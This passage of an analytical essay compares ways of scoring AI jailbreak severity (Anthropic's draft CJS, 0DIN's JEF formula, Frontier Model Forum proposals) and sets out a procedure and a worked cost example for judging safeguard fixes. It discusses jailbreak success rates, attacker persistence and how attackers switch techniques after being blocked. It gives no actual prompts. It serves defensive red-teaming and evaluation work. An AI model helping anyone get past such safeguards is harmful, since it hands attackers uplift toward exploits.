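Another set of examples uses Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in a logging program. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it in December 2021, when no other tool could, and rates that jailbreak as serious. A jailbroken model that found the same flaw today would score zero, because attackers could already find it with any scanner.

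In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so developers may be converging on what to measure.

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN uses a formula instead. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* calculates

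score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of forbidden subjects it can get answers on, and FD is the average quality of those answers. All four run from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its answers have an average quality of 80 percent. The terms come to 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which gives a score of 6.95.

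### What the scores leave out

Adding the draft CJS scores makes sense only under certain conditions, because the scores are ordinal. A 3 is worse than a 2, but not by any known amount. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, and 1 each for weaponisation and discoverability. Another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on the other three axes. Both total 7. But if each step of capability gain multiplies the harm by ten, while each step of weaponisation or discoverability doubles it, the first jailbreak is 25 times as harmful.

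Anthropic could defend the sum by treating the scores as logarithms, because expected harm is a product of several factors and adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. The zero rule fits this reading, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools should add no harm. But this defence works only if a point represents the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic offers no measurements to show that it does.

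0DIN's formula adds plain fractions, so a high value in one term can offset a very low value in another. A jailbreak that worked on every model and every subject but produced worthless answers would score 7.0, slightly more than the worked example. 0DIN probably wouldn't pay for it, because its bounties require answers to pass a quality threshold of 70 or 80 percent on standard tests. Those tests mostly check whether an answer contains certain ingredients, temperatures or passages of text, so they don't establish that instructions would work.

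Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to two software security systems besides CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. An equivalent for jailbreaks would estimate how many attackers will try one, which the jailbreak scales don't do. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization avoids adding unlike things together by using a decision tree to recommend an action, such as an immediate repair or a repair at the next routine update.

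The moving baseline in the Log4Shell example is sensible for deciding what to fix today, but it complicates before-and-after comparisons. A jailbreak could fall from CJS-3 to CJS-1 after a patch because the patch worked, or because a rival released a model that gives the same help to anyone. A developer can separate these causes by scoring the jailbreak with and without the patch on the same date. Someone still has to choose which tools count as existing alternatives, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

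The alternatives can be permissive. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44 percent of 1,849 prompts about hacking. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16 percent, and the two best for less than 1 percent. These rates measure compliance, so they don't show that the open model's answers were as useful as a stronger model's would have been.

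Developers also grade jailbreaks of their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies contest the severity of reports, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. The floor in Anthropic's draft removes some of that discretion, because nobody can lower a calculated CJS-3 to a CJS-2. The zero rule still leaves companies some discretion, because they can end the scoring if they judge the capability gain to be nil. In the argument over Amazon's report on Fable 5, the two sides disagreed about whether there was any such gain.

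An industry body doesn't fully solve the problem. *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement by the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the Forum would be helping to rate jailbreaks of its own members' models. SpaceXAI isn't listed, though its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of four models to break in FAR.AI's tests.

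Developers need to judge fixes, but even a fair score rates only the attack. Closing a CJS-4 jailbreak accomplishes little if a near-copy still works, and a modest fix can be valuable if it closes the last easy route. If one of the three vendors in the worked example owned two of the seven affected models and blocked the jailbreak completely, 0DIN's score would drop only from 6.95 to 6.15, even though that vendor's users would be entirely safe from the technique.

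FAR.AI has tried rating defences directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes only defences that developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short can't reasonably claim that the missing defences are impractical. But a list of defences can't show how well each one works, and a standard based on current practice will leave out anything that every developer has neglected.

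### A procedure for judging a fix

Before testing, the developer should write down which attackers the fix is meant to stop. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating the attacker's skills and resources, the steps of the attack, the likely damage and the steps where a model's help would matter most. The fix should target one of those bottlenecks.

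Companies base their risk thresholds on different threats, so they may judge the same fix differently. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person who could discover and exploit valuable new flaws with a model's help. One of Meta's thresholds concerns a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network on its own. A filter that stops amateurs would matter a great deal under Amazon's threshold but less under Meta's. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many thresholds depend on terms such as "significant" uplift, which leave developers to decide how much is too much.

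The developer should next agree on what counts as a violation, as Oathout and colleagues advise, and withhold whole families of attack from the people building the fix. Testers should then attack the model as real attackers would. For hacking, Oathout and colleagues recommend running the model as a coding agent and having security experts judge what it builds.

Someone with no stake in the result should repeat the test, choose some of the attacks, and have the right to publish at least the success rates and the effort involved. The retest has to cover the version that users will get, which AISI could not do for GPT-5.5.

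The developer should also measure refusals of harmless requests, using both a random sample of real traffic and matched pairs like those in XSTest. In *FORTRESS* (2025), experts wrote attacks relevant to national-security and public-safety law and paired each with a harmless request. One pair consists of requests for laboratory protocols, one for a nerve agent and one for aspirin. A fix that blocks both is blocking chemistry requests too broadly. Oathout and colleagues score the request and the answer separately and count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

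Then the developer should look for problems that the fix itself creates. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to review every safety measure for new hazards and for changes to the risks they have already estimated. For example, an extra alarm on a hospital monitor might create a hazard if it sounds so often that nurses silence it. For a language model, the review would cover what a refusal reveals, who could set off a filter on purpose, which model answers when the main one doesn't, and whether people will supervise an agent less because they trust the fix.

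Finally, the developer should decide in advance what would lead it to withdraw the fix. Otherwise, filters tend to accumulate, because an engineer who removes one risks being blamed for the next incident.

### Two invented fixes

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant that handles 20 million requests a year, and someone reports a jailbreak that makes it write working exploits. The company considers retraining its classifier on the reported technique and asking for identification whenever an account sets off three warnings in a day.

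Its threat model assumes 200 moderately skilled criminals a year, each of whom would do $20,000 of damage if they succeeded. It also assumes that half of them would persist for six hours, 45 percent for eight and 10 percent for forty. An outside team produces the attack results, and the company measures interruptions on its own traffic.

| | No fix | Retrained classifier | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
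| Reported jailbreak succeeds, per request | 80% | 1% | 80% |
| Unseen attack families succeed, per request | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Hours an adaptive tester needs for one exploit | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| Attackers who persist that long | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Damage from attacks per year | $2.0m | $1.8m | $0.4m |
| Extra interruptions of harmless work | 0 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of those interruptions | 0 | $0.2m | $0.1m |
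| Expected cost of new hazards | 0 | 0 | $0.5m |
| Total | $2.0m | $2.0m | $1.0m |

An attacker blocked by the classifier finds another technique in two more hours. The identity check works because an exploit takes about 60 requests. Even the reported jailbreak fails on a fifth of them, setting off about 12 warnings, enough to use up roughly four accounts. Yet when testers replay the reported attack, the classifier looks excellent and the identity check looks useless.

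The review for new hazards changes the result considerably, because the company would have to hold copies of passports to check identities. With an estimated 1 percent chance of a leak each year and $50 million in damage, this adds $0.5 million a year to the expected cost. At a 3 percent chance, the identity check would be no better than leaving the jailbreak alone. The company might avoid most of this added cost by deleting each document after the check.

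The comparison should also include the two fixes together. Each attempt the classifier blocks brings an account closer to an identity check, so the classifier could reduce risk more when added to identity checks than it does alone.

The company can use the same figures to decide when to withdraw the identity check. The check costs $0.6 million a year, so it has to stop at least 30 attackers to pay for itself. If stolen accounts became so cheap that more than 35 percent of the 200 attackers got through, the company should drop or redesign the check. It should also repeat the comparison whenever a freely available model becomes able to write the same exploits, because attackers could then use that model instead.

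The success rates, hours and interruptions are measured, but the number of attackers, their persistence, the damage they do and the chance of a leak have to be judged, however well the model is tested. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) illustrates how uncertain such judgements are. Nine security experts estimated how much AI would change each factor in one risk model, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage, varied much more than their other estimates.

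That uncertainty could change which option is best. The identity check is worthwhile only if there are more than 75 attackers a year, and the classifier on its own only if there are more than 200. With 50 attackers, the company would do best to adopt neither. The totals also count a dollar lost by a stranger whose systems get hacked the same as a dollar of inconvenience for a paying customer, and the company cannot test whether that is right.
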